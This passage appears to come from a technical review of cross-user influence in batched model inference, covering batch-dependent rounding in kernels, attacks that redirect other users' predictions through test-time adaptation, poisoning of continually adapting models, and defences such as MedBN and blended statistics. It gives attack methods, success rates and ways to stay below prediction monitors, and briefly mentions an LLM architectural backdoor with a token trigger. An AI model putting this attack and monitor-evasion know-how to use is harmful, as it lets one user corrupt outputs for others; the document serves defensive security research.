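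Xie and colleagues packed two requests into one pass through a model, kept attention separate between them, and replaced the second request's text with other text of the same length. The first request's results did not change in either of two controls, the model in its usual 16-bit format and a deployed 8-bit matrix multiplication that scales each token's row separately. Because the fast methods under test also use 8-bit numbers, the second control helps rule out low precision alone as the cause of the changes seen with those methods.

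The identical-input repeat also has to run under the same conditions as the swap test. In a related test by the same researchers, two of the fast methods gave identical numbers each time they processed the same input, but some log probabilities changed when the researchers repeated the experiment in a separate software container. An assessor who ran the original batch in one container and the swapped batch in another could mistake this difference for an effect of the swap.

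Comparing probabilities can reveal coupling that the generated text doesn't show. For one fast method, the neighbour's text changed the target's next-word probabilities in every pair of requests, but it changed the most likely word in only 12% to 13% of them. An assessor who compared only the generated text after one step would have missed most of the coupling. Access to the model's intermediate values also helps, because the mixing happens where the target's row first changes. In one of the models Xie and colleagues tested, the difference appeared in the first layer, before any attention, which pointed to the matrix multiplication.

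To test for carried influence, the assessor starts from a fresh copy of the model, processes a batch that contains the neighbour, and then processes the target in a later batch. They repeat this from another fresh copy with the neighbour's content replaced. If the target's result differs between the two runs by more than the noise, something the first batch left behind has affected it.

### Why an unchanged output proves little

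A single confirmed change proves that coupling exists, but a long series of unchanged outputs is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a test tries only some of the inputs a neighbour could send. If 300 randomly chosen replacements leave the target unchanged, the assessor can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of replacements chosen in the same way would have any effect. This bound doesn't apply to an attacker, who doesn't choose inputs at random.

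This gap can be very wide for an architectural backdoor. Suppose the trigger is two particular tokens at the start of a request, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 2.5 billion possible openings, so a million swap tests with random openings would have a 0.04% chance of including the right one. The Batch Isolation Checker finds the same backdoor without the trigger, because the path between the two users is in the graph whether or not a request activates it.

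Routing limits cause a milder version of the problem. If an expert accepts at most 20 tokens and receives 12 from the batch, replacing one neighbour may never fill it. The assessor would see no change, although an attacker who controls more inputs in the batch could push the target's token out. Because the sorting stage has already shown that the model contains such a router, the assessor can design neighbours that compete for the same expert.

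### Rounding that depends on the size of the batch

A system can lack batch invariance and still keep every customer's data separate. An assessor who confuses batch invariance with isolation may report a leak that doesn't exist or apply a fix that doesn't stop a real leak.

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examined how rounding makes a language model's answers vary with batch size. Suppose a chip keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4, which could all come from the same person's row. If it adds 1,000 and 4 first, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and 1,008 rounds to 1,010.

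The order in which a row's numbers are added depends on how the chip divides the work. A graphics processor has many cores, and each operation runs as a small program called a kernel. When the batch has many rows, a kernel can give each core whole rows to add up. With only a few rows, that would leave most cores idle, so the kernel may split each row's sum into pieces, give the pieces to different cores and combine the partial results. A customer's answer can then depend on how busy the server is, even though the sum includes no one else's data.

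The effect is large enough to change what a model writes. Thinking Machines Lab asked a language model with 235 billion parameters about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times, with random sampling turned off. The model produced 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Starting at the 103rd, 992 answers gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". When the researchers switched to kernels that add each row's numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

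Thinking Machines Lab says that information leaking between requests does not cause the variation. It gives batch normalisation as an example of an operation that does make one request's output depend on other requests. The two tests in the table below distinguish these cases.

| Computation | Change only the number of neighbours | Change only a neighbour's content |
|---|---|---|
| Row-local, with a fixed order of addition | No change | No change |
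| Row-local, with an order that depends on batch size | Small changes possible | No change |
| Batch normalisation with batch statistics | Change | Change |

Adding numbers in a fixed order doesn't isolate the samples in a batch from one another. The matrix multiplication in vLLM's *batch invariant* module uses a fixed order, which makes the rounding repeatable. But if a model averages four customers' values, the result still depends on all four. Xie and colleagues make the same point about fast matrix multiplication, where the problem comes from the choice of numbers to add.

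### Batch dependence in released kernels

Bao, Wang and Chen (*God Does Not Play Dice*, 2026) measured how often kernels written by AI agents give batch-dependent results. Developers increasingly use such agents to produce faster kernels, and normally accept a kernel if it is fast and its output matches a reference within a small tolerance. A kernel can pass that test even if the last digits of its output depend on the batch. The researchers examined 131 released kernels, of which 83 process separate samples in a batch. In 19 of those 83 (23%), they confirmed that an unchanged sample's output depended on its batch.

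Their definition is wider than the one above. It requires a sample's output to be identical, down to the last bit, regardless of the batch's size, the sample's position in it and the other samples' content. A kernel that met this standard for every possible batch would also be isolated, but a kernel that fails it doesn't necessarily mix samples. The researchers' routine test compares a sample processed alone with the same sample in larger batches, so a difference could come from rounding or from mixing. The mechanisms they confirmed were changes in how the kernel divides the work, the order in which it adds numbers and which algorithm it selects. These are all changes in how the computation is carried out, so the 19 cases are not known leaks of users' content.

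Attention kernels did worst, with confirmed violations in at least half of those the test applied to. Some kernels for linear attention, a variant that needs less computation, also had violations, but fewer than half failed. The researchers found suspicious code in mixture-of-experts kernels but confirmed no violations. These rates come from one set of AI-written kernels, mostly from a public benchmark site, and may not hold for the kernels that large services use. Bao and colleagues measured only the kernels' direct outputs, not how the differences affected generated text.

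One of the attention kernels decides how many pieces to split a sum into from the batch size and the average amount of stored text per conversation. A neighbour with a very long conversation can therefore change the rounding in someone else's answer. In principle, this reveals something about the length of the neighbour's conversation, though nothing about its words, so execution and disclosure aren't perfectly separate. Küchler and colleagues treat array sizes as public and suggest padding where they need to stay secret. An operator whose customers would object to revealing even the length should count it as part of the content when defining isolation.

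Bao and colleagues also compared inspecting code with running it, using 200 kernels, 100 of which had a confirmed violation. A program that analysed the source code for known patterns found 83 of the violations. Running each kernel on several batch sizes found 55, including nine that the code analysis had missed. Neither method found the remaining eight. The code analysis had trouble following dependencies between files, and the runtime test covered only a few batch sizes.

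## Test-time adaptation: influence within one batch

Test-time adaptation adjusts a model to each batch before classifying it, so the samples in a batch influence one another by design. A classifier trained on clear photographs makes more mistakes on foggy or noisy ones, and the people who run it often have neither labels for the new photographs nor access to the training data. They can still adapt the model using the new photographs themselves, which show what the new conditions look like. This improves accuracy, but it also lets anyone who can place images in the batch change the labels that other people's images receive.

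### Adapting first, predicting second

For each batch, the system goes through the same cycle:

1. It collects unlabelled inputs, usually 200 at a time in the experiments below.
2. In every batch-normalisation layer, it replaces the stored mean and variance with those of the current batch.
3. In some methods, it also takes a gradient step on a loss that needs no labels.
4. It classifies the same batch with the adjusted model.

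A system that skips step 3 uses test-time batch normalisation. The best-known method that includes it is TENT, which Wang and colleagues published in 2021. TENT's loss is the entropy of the model's predictions,

H = −Σ p_c · log p_c

where p_c is the probability the model gives to class c. Entropy is low when the model is confident. With two classes, a prediction of 0.6 and 0.4 has an entropy of 0.67, and a prediction of 0.9 and 0.1 has an entropy of 0.33. TENT averages the entropy over the batch and takes a step that lowers it, changing only the learned scale and shift that follow each normalisation. Other methods, known as pseudo-labelling, treat the model's own predictions as if they were correct labels and train on those. All of this takes little computation, which is why *FedPoisonTTP* (2025) describes such methods as attractive for fitting a shared model to each client in federated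 learning.

Wu and colleagues measured the benefit of test-time adaptation on three standard benchmarks. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C contain small pictures in 10 and 100 classes, and ImageNet-C contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each applies 15 kinds of corruption, such as fog, blur and noise, at five levels of severity. At the middle level, all six adaptation methods they tried raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points on CIFAR-10-C, 10 on CIFAR-100-C and 12 on ImageNet-C.

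Most of this benefit depends on step 2. When the researchers kept the stored statistics and let the methods change only the scale and shift, accuracy fell by about 15% to 50%. An operator who switches off batch statistics to isolate users therefore loses most of the benefit of adapting.

### Two routes from one image to another

A malicious image can reach an untouched one through the batch statistics or through the gradient step.

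The statistics route is the one in the background example, where a neighbour's activation of 10 turned the victim's normalised value from 1.41 into −0.28. An attacker who knows the model can calculate this effect in advance. Let z_v be the victim's normalised activation in one channel and z_a the attacker's. If the attacker's activation rises slightly, z_v changes at the rate

−(1 + z_v · z_a) / (nσ)

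where n is the batch size and σ the standard deviation. In the original batch of 1, 2, 3 and 2, this comes to −0.35, so raising the last activation from 2 to 2.1 lowers the victim's 1.41 by nearly 0.04. The effect of one image in one channel shrinks as the batch grows. But a deep network has many channels and dozens of normalisation layers, and the attacker can trace all these small effects back to the pixels of several images at once.

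The gradient route works through parameters that all the images share. Suppose a model adds the same shift β to each image's score and answers "cat" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. β starts at zero, and the victim's image scores −0.1, so on its own it would be classified as a dog. The attacker submits three images that each score 1.5, which the model classifies as cats with 82% confidence. An image's entropy falls as its total moves further from zero, so lowering the entropy makes the attacker's images push β up and the victim's push it slightly down. One step with a learning rate of 1 raises β to 0.16, which brings the victim's total to 0.06 and changes the model's answer to "cat".

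Real systems take much smaller steps. Wu and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.001, so one batch changes the parameters very little, but these changes can build up over later batches.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

Wu and colleagues turned the statistics route into an attack on full-size classifiers, which they called the Distribution Invading Attack. By their account, nobody had studied the adversarial risks of test-time adaptation before. The attacker looks for a set of malicious images M that solves

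minimise over M: ℓ( f(x; θ*(M ∪ R)), y′ )

Here x is the victim's image, y′ is the wrong label the attacker wants, R is the rest of the batch (including x), and θ*(M ∪ R) is the model after adapting to the whole batch. The loss ℓ is small when the adapted model gives x the label y′.

Finding the best malicious images is a nested optimisation problem, because every change to an image changes how the model adapts. The attacker would have to repeat the adaptation at each step of the search. Wu and colleagues simplified this by assuming that the gradient step doesn't change the parameters. Then only the means and variances depend on the malicious images, and one pass through the model computes them. Including the gradient step made the search about ten times slower and usually changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. Under this assumption, the attacker also doesn't need to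 know which adaptation method the system uses.

The search resembles the standard way of making adversarial images. The attacker calculates how each pixel of the malicious images affects the loss, adjusts the pixels slightly in the direction that helps the attack, and repeats. However, the victim's image never changes, so protecting it from tampering, which would prevent an ordinary adversarial attack, does not prevent this one.

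The attacker can pursue other goals by changing the loss. An indiscriminate attack raises the error rate on the other images in the batch. A stealthy targeted attack aims for one wrong label and adds a penalty for changing the predictions on the other images.

### How many malicious images it takes

For the targeted attack, Wu and colleagues randomly chose one victim image and one wrong label in each batch of 200. They ran 750 trials on each CIFAR benchmark and 375 on ImageNet-C. The ranges below cover test-time batch normalisation, TENT and four pseudo-labelling methods.

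| Benchmark | Malicious images in a batch of 200 | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 10 (5%) | 23–26% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 20 (10%) | 46–55% |
| CIFAR-10-C | 40 (20%) | 83–93% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 10 (5%) | 26–47% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 20 (10%) | 72–94% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 40 (20%) | over 99% |
| ImageNet-C | 5 (2.5%) | 58–81% |
| ImageNet-C | 10 (5%) | 93–99% |
| ImageNet-C | 20 (10%) | 100% |

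The best-known result is an attack success rate of over 92% on ImageNet-C when the attacker controls 5% of the batch. With the same share, attacks on CIFAR-10-C succeeded only about a quarter of the time, so 5% may be more or less than an attacker needs for a different task.

The attack's success also depends on how the images are corrupted. With five malicious images on ImageNet-C, the attack on test-time batch normalisation succeeded in 96% of batches with altered contrast but only 48% of those with altered brightness, although each figure comes from just 25 batches. Success rose with the severity of the corruption, which Wu and colleagues attribute to the model being less confident. The attack therefore works best when operators have the strongest reason to adapt the model.

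A higher learning rate weakens an attack that doesn't account for the gradient step, but only when the attacker has few images. When the researchers raised the rate from 0.001 to 0.005, the attack's success rate against TENT fell from 76% to 52% with five malicious images but stayed at 100% with 20.

*MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested the attack at several batch sizes. On CIFAR-10-C, with the attacker controlling about 20% of each batch, the attack succeeded against test-time batch normalisation in 84% to 88% of trials at every size tested from 200 down to 16. An attacker with about three images in a batch of 16 therefore did about as well as one with 40 in a batch of 200. This supports the earlier assumption that the required share stays similar in smaller batches, at least for this benchmark and share.

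On ImageNet-C, the indiscriminate version used 20 malicious images to raise the error rate of test-time batch normalisation on the untouched images from 48% to 79%. This 31-point increase outweighed the roughly 12 points that adaptation had gained. On CIFAR-10-C, Wu and colleagues' stealthy version succeeded against the victim more than 75% of the time while lowering accuracy on other images by about 2%.

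The malicious images can also look ordinary. Wu and colleagues let each pixel change by at most 8 steps out of 255, which is almost invisible, and the attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time on ImageNet-C with 32 such images in a batch. They also drew artificial snowflakes at random positions on clean photographs, tuned the flakes' intensity and direction for the attack, and mixed 20 of these photographs into batches of snowy ones. This succeeded at least 60% of the time against all six methods.

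For all their success rates, Wu and colleagues assume the white-box attacker described earlier, who can also read the rest of the batch. Park and colleagues relaxed part of this assumption by giving the attacker only the original weights while the model continued to adapt. With 40 malicious images in a batch of 200, success against TENT fell from 72% to 54%.

### An attack that affects only marked images

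In May 2026, Nguyen and Nguyen published an attack that needs no access to anyone else's images. It also fixes a weakness that could expose earlier attacks. An attacker who tries to make the model read stop signs as "go" signs tends to pull every similar image towards the same label, so the model predicts that label unusually often, which an operator could notice. In the newer attack, only images that carry a chosen mark, or trigger, should receive the wrong label, whatever they show.

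The attacker prepares the attack on a local copy of the original model. They repeatedly divide their own images into three groups: stand-ins for victims' images, which carry the trigger; stand-ins for harmless images; and malicious images, whose pixels they adjust. They change the proportions each time so that the malicious images work in batches of different composition. The adjustments must move predictions for triggered images towards the wrong label without changing those for harmless images. A shift in the batch statistics affects every image, but its effect depends on each image's activations, so the attacker can look for shifts that most affect images with the trigger.

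In 99.9% of the steps, a change that improved either success or stealth hurt the other. Adding the two losses together reduced the success rate to 38%, so Nguyen and Nguyen wrote an update rule that puts success first and improves stealth only where doing so does little harm to success. The rule raised the success rate to 91% in the same comparison.

They tested five adaptation methods, including TENT, with a visible patch or a faint wave pattern as the trigger. Success rates ranged from 79% to 96% on CIFAR-10-C, 67% to 93% on CIFAR-100-C and 88% to 97% on ImageNet-C. They summarise these results as around 90%. Without the malicious images, the trigger produced the target label less than 4% of the time.

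The attacker supplied half of each batch in these tests. Average success was about 60% when the share varied evenly between 10% and 50%, and about 38% when it stayed mostly near 10%. Two earlier attacks, FCA and Su and colleagues' RTTDP, stayed below 15% under the same varying shares, even after Nguyen and Nguyen adapted them to use triggers. An outsider would rarely supply half a batch on a busy service, so the lower figures are more relevant there.

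### What monitoring the predictions can reveal

An operator has no correct labels during use and so can't measure accuracy directly, but can monitor how often the model predicts each label. Nguyen and Nguyen compared these frequencies with and without an attack using KL divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they match. The divergence was 0.006 for their attack and more than 0.03 for attacks aimed at whole classes.

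Such a monitor would not detect a single redirected image. If ten classes are equally common, each appears about 20 times in a batch of 200, with a standard deviation of about 4, so one extra prediction for a label is within normal variation. The monitor can detect only an attack that also changes many other predictions.

Two other measures did change under attack, though less for the new attack than for FCA. One compares the spread of prediction entropies with that under ordinary adaptation. On CIFAR-10-C, it was 0.23 for the new attack, 0.60 for FCA and 0.16 for RTTDP. The other is how often the model changes its answer after a slight change to an image, and it ranks the attacks in the same order.

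It is less clear whether an operator could act on that trace. Nguyen and Nguyen did not set an alarm threshold or measure how often ordinary changes in the weather or the camera would cause false alarms. They also left it to future work to study monitors that track changes over time or examine the model's internal activations.

### Blending in the stored statistics

The simplest defence keeps some of the stored statistics. The layer uses a weighted average,

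μ = τ·μ_stored + (1 − τ)·μ_batch

and does the same for the variance. With τ = 0 it relies entirely on the batch, and with τ = 1 it ignores the batch and isolates the samples. In the background example, the stored mean was 2 and the stored variance 0.5, and the batch containing the 10 had a mean of 4 and a variance of 12.5. With τ = 0.6, the layer uses a mean of 2.8 and a variance of 5.3, and the victim's 3 becomes 0.09. It no longer falls below zero, but it is still far from 1.41.

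Wu and colleagues found that setting τ to 0.6 made their attack less successful without lowering accuracy on corrupted ImageNet-C images, but higher values reduced accuracy. An operator would need labelled examples of the new conditions to find the best value, and operators usually adapt because they lack such examples.

Treating later layers differently helps further. Wu and colleagues compared the statistics with and without the attack in all 53 normalisation layers of a network and found little difference until the last few, where the difference rose sharply. They therefore used only stored statistics in the final layers and blended stored and batch statistics in the rest. Doing this for up to 16 layers reduced accuracy by about 2%. Together, the two changes cut the success rate of attacks with 20 malicious images on ImageNet-C from 100% to about 50%. With 40 malicious images, attacks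 on an ordinary model still succeeded about 80% of the time.

Park and colleagues tested this combination on the most severe corruptions. With a 20% share, it cut attack success from 84% to 34% on CIFAR-10-C and from 92% to 17% on CIFAR-100-C, and with a 10% share on ImageNet-C, from 98% to 32%. A running average that started from the training statistics and gave each new batch a weight of one fifth reduced attack success further, to 18%, 9% and 11% respectively. However, it also carries some of each batch's influence into the next.

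### Starting from an adversarially trained model

Adversarial training teaches a model to classify images altered to fool it. Wu and colleagues expected such models to tolerate disturbed statistics better, because the altered images also shift the statistics during training. On ImageNet-C, starting from these models cut the success rate of an attack with eight malicious images by about 80%, but an attack with 32 still succeeded more than 70% of the time. Adding the blend with τ = 0.6 lowered the success rate with 20 malicious images to about 20%.

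The loss of accuracy from adversarial training is clearest on clean images. A standard network classified 94.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 87.0% to 88.3% for three adversarially trained networks of the same type. Adaptation raised their accuracy to between 88.4% and 93.1% with the best method for each. On corrupted ImageNet-C images, the adversarially trained models were about 10 points less accurate than the standard one before adaptation and about as accurate after it.

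### Replacing the mean with a median

An attacker can move a batch's mean arbitrarily far with one extreme value, but that value barely moves the median. Park and colleagues' defence, MedBN, subtracts the batch median and divides by the square root of the average squared distance from that median. It needs no retraining and works with any method that adapts batch-normalisation layers.

In the background example, the original activations 1, 2, 3 and 2 have a median of 2. If the attacker replaces the last one with 10, the median rises to 2.5 and stays there however much larger the attacker makes that value.

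| Fourth activation | Mean | The victim's 3, using the mean | Median | The victim's 3, using the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.41 | 2 | 1.41 |
| 6 | 3 | 0 | 2.5 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 4 | −0.28 | 2.5 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 26.5 | −0.55 | 2.5 | 0.01 |

The median keeps the victim's value above zero, so a ReLU no longer sets it to zero. But the attacker can still shrink it almost to zero, because the divisor is an average, which one large number inflates. Park and colleagues also tried a median for the divisor, which gave a strong defence but reduced accuracy substantially, so they kept the average.

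They prove that the median stays within the range of the honest values as long as the attacker controls fewer than half of the values in the batch, but that range can be wide. If all the malicious values are larger than all the honest ones, an attacker who controls 5% of the batch moves the median to about the 53rd percentile of the honest values. With 20% it reaches the 63rd percentile, and with 40% the 83rd.

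The results below are for test-time batch normalisation under the most severe corruptions. The two columns on the right show the error rate when nobody attacks.

| Benchmark and attacker's share | Success against the mean | Success against the median | Error with the mean, no attack | Error with the median, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C, 20% | 83.9% | 19.2% | 14.9% | 15.2% |
| CIFAR-100-C, 20% | 91.8% | 2.8% | 40.1% | 40.8% |
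| ImageNet-C, 10% | 97.8% | 0.4% | 66.6% | 69.6% |

Using the median instead of the mean lowers accuracy slightly on the CIFAR benchmarks and by about 3 points on ImageNet-C. The median protects less well as the attacker controls more of the batch. When the attacker controlled 40% of the batch on CIFAR-10-C, the attack succeeded 38% of the time against the median, compared with 99% against the mean.

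Park and colleagues also tried to get around the median with an attack that keeps the malicious values' median close to that of the honest ones. It succeeded only 7% of the time against MedBN, but this is weak evidence for the defence because the added requirement weakened the attack, cutting its success against ordinary batch normalisation from 72% to 32%. A better test would be an attack that does more damage to MedBN than the original one.

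### The defences against the 2026 attack

Nguyen and Nguyen's attack was much closer to such a test. On CIFAR-10-C, it succeeded 72% to 84% of the time against MedBN, compared with 79% to 96% against ordinary batch normalisation. They argue that MedBN had looked stronger than it was because it gives attackers little gradient information for improving their images. A small change to a value doesn't affect the median unless that value is the median. Their attacker prepares the images on the original model, which uses ordinary means, and the images still work when the live system uses medians.

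The attacker's share of the batch may also explain the difference. Park and colleagues allowed the attacker at most 40%, but Nguyen and Nguyen's standard set-up allows half, which is where the guarantee ends. Nguyen and Nguyen report no MedBN results for smaller shares, so their test doesn't separate the effect of the attack method from that of the attacker's extra images.

Filtering out uncertain images did not help. Some adaptation methods skip images with high entropy, since the model's guesses about them may be wrong. In both studies, the malicious images had low entropy. In Park and colleagues' tests, malicious images made up 20% of the batch before filtering and at least 15% after. These filters also only control which images contribute to the gradient step. In the methods Wu and colleagues tested, every image still entered the batch statistics.

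Averaging the model's weights over time worked better at first, reducing the 2026 attack's success rate to about 13%. The rate rose back to about 41% when the attacker also blurred, cropped and flipped their images during preparation. A defence that tries to remove the trigger from incoming images cut the success rate with the visible patch from 79–93% to 51–66%. Nguyen and Nguyen did not test blended statistics, special treatment of later layers or adversarially trained models, so the evidence for these defences still comes from the older attack.

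### Other normalisation layers and single inputs

Many models, including most language models, use layer normalisation instead of batch normalisation. Layer normalisation computes the mean and variance over the features of a single sample or token, so one input cannot affect another through these statistics. It can still affect others in its batch through gradients if the system updates shared parameters before it predicts. If the system predicts first and updates afterwards, a malicious input can affect only later batches.

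It is unclear how strong the gradient route is by itself. Wu and colleagues note that an attack on a model without batch normalisation would have to include the gradient step, which they otherwise left out, but all their reported success rates come from networks with batch normalisation. The five methods that Nguyen and Nguyen attacked also depend on batch normalisation. Someone assessing a model without it would need to run the swap test with adaptation switched on, using the deployed system's learning rate and number of steps.

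Adapting to one input at a time removes both routes. One such method, MEMO, makes several altered copies of a single image, adjusts the model to make its predictions for the copies confident and consistent, and then classifies the original. The copies form a batch, but they all come from the same person. Another approach leaves the model unchanged and uses an image generator to make the input look more like the training data. Wu and colleagues left single-input methods out of their tests because each prediction is independent, and they note that these methods usually perform worse than adaptation to a whole batch. Predictions stay independent only if the system restores the original parameters after every input, because otherwise the next person's result depends on the previous person's image.

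## Continual adaptation and online learning: influence on later batches

If a system keeps the changes it makes while processing one batch, that batch can affect people whose inputs arrive later. Continual test-time adaptation keeps its changes on purpose, adjusting the same model as unlabelled inputs arrive so that the model can follow changes in the weather or the camera. Online learning does the same with labelled data, as when a spam filter trains on each day's reports. In both cases, an attacker doesn't need to share a batch with the victim, but the change they cause has to last through whatever the system processes in between.

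### How long one input affects a stored estimate

Suppose a system stores a running estimate and updates it by the rule

new = 0.9 × old + 0.1 × input

An estimate that keeps 0.9 of its old value and adds 0.1 of each new input moves from 0 to 1.0 when someone sends a 10. After ten further inputs of 0, it is still 0.35. Each new input multiplies the remaining effect of the 10 by 0.9, so the effect halves about every 6.6 steps and drops below 1% of its original size after 44. If the estimate instead kept 0.999 of its old value and added 0.001 of each input, it would be harder to move but slower to recover. The same 10 would move it by only 0.01, but that change would take 693 steps to halve.

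The effect grows when an attacker sends extreme inputs repeatedly. If one input in every ten is 10 and the rest are 0, the estimate settles into a cycle between 0.59 and 1.54, with an average of 1.0. If every input is 10, the estimate reaches 5.2 after seven inputs and 9.0 after 22. The long-run average depends on the attacker's share of the stream and the size of their inputs. Forgetting therefore limits the damage from a single burst, but not from an attacker who keeps sending inputs.

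### When the influence persists or grows

Gradient updates can also erase the effect of earlier inputs. Suppose a system trains a single number θ to match its inputs, using the loss ½(θ − x)² for each input x. One step with a learning rate of 0.1 gives θ ← 0.9θ + 0.1x, which is the same update as the running estimate. Later inputs gradually erase the attacker's change because they pull θ towards a value that doesn't depend on the attack.

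Without that pull, the change persists. In a simple spam filter with one weight per word, a message updates only the weights of the words it contains, so an attacker's change to the weight of a rare word lasts until another message uses that word.

Self-training can even make the change grow. In the earlier example with cats and dogs, three malicious images raised a shared shift β from 0 to 0.16. A dog image that scored −0.1 then had a total of 0.06, so the model classified it as a cat. Suppose every later image is an unaltered image of a dog that also scores −0.1. Training on correct labels would push β back down, but TENT makes the model more confident in its current predictions, so each batch pushes β further up. After ten of these batches, the total is 0.56, and the model classifies the dogs as cats with 64% confidence.

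A model can also deteriorate without an attacker, so an operator can't conclude that someone is attacking a model just because it gets worse over time. Su and colleagues ran TENT continually on CIFAR-100-C, with the most severe level of each corruption, and it misclassified 60.3% of images, compared with 46.2% for the same model without adaptation.

### Poisoning a model before the victim arrives

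In *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, Cong and colleagues present TePA, which they claim is the first attack of this kind. The attacker wants to lower the model's accuracy for everyone. They know which adaptation method the system uses and have images similar to the model's training data, but they don't know the model's architecture or parameters, never see its answers, and can't choose when their images reach it.

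The researchers attacked four adaptation methods:

- TTT, or test-time training, turns each incoming image by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees and trains the model to recognise the rotation. This changes all the layers that extract features from images.
- DUA keeps a running estimate of the mean and variance in each batch-normalisation layer, much like the rule above.
- TENT, described in the previous section, and RPL, a pseudo-labelling method that adjusts the same parameters, adapt to batches of 200 images.

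To attack TTT, TENT and RPL, the attacker trains a substitute model and uses it to craft images. The images for TTT make the substitute predict rotations incorrectly, and those for TENT and RPL make its predictions as uncertain as possible. Attacking DUA requires no substitute, because images with added random noise are enough to disturb its stored statistics.

The researchers measured the effect on later inputs using a separate set of 1,000 test images, and they prevented the test itself from making any lasting changes to the model.

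| Method | Poisoned images | Test images | Fall in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DUA | 10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | 34.4 |
| TTT | 100 | Glass blur, CIFAR-10-C | 36.9 |
| TENT | 8,000 | Altered contrast, CIFAR-10-C | 15.2 |
| RPL | 8,000 | Altered contrast, CIFAR-10-C | 10.1 |

The first row is the paper's best-known result, a fall in accuracy from 76.2% to 41.8% after ten images. The introduction attributes it to TTT, but the detailed results and the starting accuracy show that it is for DUA.

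The differences between the methods partly reflect what each one keeps from one batch to the next. TENT and RPL discard each batch's mean and variance after using them, so a poisoned batch can affect later ones only through the learned scale and shift. DUA carries the mean and variance forward, and TTT carries forward changes to most of the network.

The TTT result also helps show how much damage gradient updates can do without batch normalisation, which the attacks within one batch left unclear. TTT adapts to one image at a time, and these models used group normalisation, which computes its statistics within a single image. No image could affect another through shared statistics, yet accuracy on blurred images still fell from 63.9% to 27.0%.

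### Why ten images were enough

DUA doesn't give every input the same weight. With the settings in this experiment, the t-th input gets a weight of

0.1 × 0.94ᵗ + 0.005

The first input therefore counts for 9.9% of the new estimate, while inputs that arrive much later count for about 0.5% each. Ten poisoned images make up about 55% of the stored statistics if they come first, but only about 5% if they arrive after a thousand others. The headline result therefore applies mainly to a freshly started model, and an assessor should not assume that ten images would have the same effect on one that has been running for a week.

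Cong and colleagues also tested streams in which poisoned and honest images arrived in random order. They report that accuracy fell by about 6 points when one input in ten was poisoned. When half the inputs were poisoned, a TTT model's accuracy on clean images fell from 93.4% to 88.5%. TENT lost 2.9 to 11.6 points, depending on the test images, when a fifth of the stream was poisoned. These losses are much smaller than those from an uninterrupted run of poisoned inputs.

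The order of the images made a large difference. The researchers gave a DUA model 500 poisoned images and 500 honest ones with glass blur. Its final accuracy on blurred images was 66.2% when the poisoned images came first and 44.4% when they came last. The model scored 58.1% before any adaptation, so in both cases the later images had undone the effect of the earlier ones.

A poisoned model needs a fair number of unpoisoned images to recover. The DUA model returned to about 66% accuracy after 500 unpoisoned images, whether it had first processed 50 or 500 poisoned ones. After only 20 poisoned images, 100 unpoisoned ones brought it back to 64.5%. Processing many unpoisoned images before an attack gives only limited protection. For TTT, 5,000 unpoisoned images raised accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned ones then cut it by 22.6 points. Those 100 images were less than 2% of everything the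 model had processed, but they arrived together at the end.

### An attacker who can't see the model or other users' images

Su and colleagues asked how much of the danger remains under conditions they consider realistic. Their attack, RTTDP, relies on the local copy described earlier and uses no images from other users. They place poisoned batches between ordinary ones, so their experiments mostly measure how poisoned batches affect later ones.

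The attacker uses their own clean images as substitutes for other users' images. At first this worked badly, because images altered to fool a model tend to produce unusual values in its middle layers, so what the model learns from them has little effect on how it classifies ordinary images. RTTDP adds a constraint that keeps the statistics of the middle layers close to those produced by the unaltered images. With one version of the attack on TENT, adding the constraint raised the error rate on other users' CIFAR-10-C images from 20.2% to 54.1%.

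The attack has two versions. In the high-entropy version, the poisoned images push the model to spread its probability evenly over all the wrong classes. This uncertainty produces large gradients, which suits an attack on TENT, but a filter can easily spot the images. In the low-entropy version, the images make the model confident in a wrong class. The attacker assigns a different wrong class to each true class so that the model doesn't predict one label far too often.

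The table shows error rates on other users' images when poisoned images make up half the stream. It compares RTTDP with TePA and with the Distribution Invading Attack of Wu and colleagues, both of which Su and colleagues modified for the new conditions. Without adaptation, the model misclassified 43.8% of these images.

| Method | How it limits updates | No attack | Wu and colleagues' attack, adapted | TePA, adapted | RTTDP, stronger version |
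|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | No limit | 19.7% | 26.0% | 33.8% | 73.9% |
| EATA | Skips uncertain images and keeps parameters near their original values | 18.0% | 18.9% | 23.4% | 45.2% |
| SAR | Filters images and favours stable solutions | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.5% | 26.8% |
| CoTTA | Averages weights over time, uses altered copies of each image and restores some weights | 16.5% | 17.7% | 16.6% | 18.1% |
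| ROID | Keeps mixing the original weights back in | 16.4% | 17.8% | 18.8% | 19.1% |

The outcome depends heavily on the adaptation method. TENT ends up far worse than a model that was never adapted, while CoTTA and ROID keep almost all of their benefit. The pattern is weaker on ImageNet-C, where RTTDP raised TENT's error from 63.5% to 78.0%, still below the unadapted model's 82.1%.

Half of the stream is a lot for one attacker to supply. Su and colleagues also tried smaller shares on CIFAR-10-C:

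| Method | Stronger version of RTTDP | 10% poisoned | 20% poisoned | 50% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TENT | High-entropy | 39.2% | 62.2% | 73.9% |
| EATA | Low-entropy | 22.2% | 28.3% | 45.2% |
| SAR | Low-entropy | 19.9% | 21.3% | 26.8% |

They conclude that the attacks work at every share of poisoned data. This is clearly true for TENT, whose error rate nearly doubled when 10% of the stream was poisoned. For SAR, the same share added only one percentage point, which an operator would struggle to distinguish from ordinary variation. Concentrating the poison in a short period made the attacks slightly stronger in most cases on CIFAR-10-C, but raised TENT's error by only about one point.

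### Did the earlier work overstate the risk?

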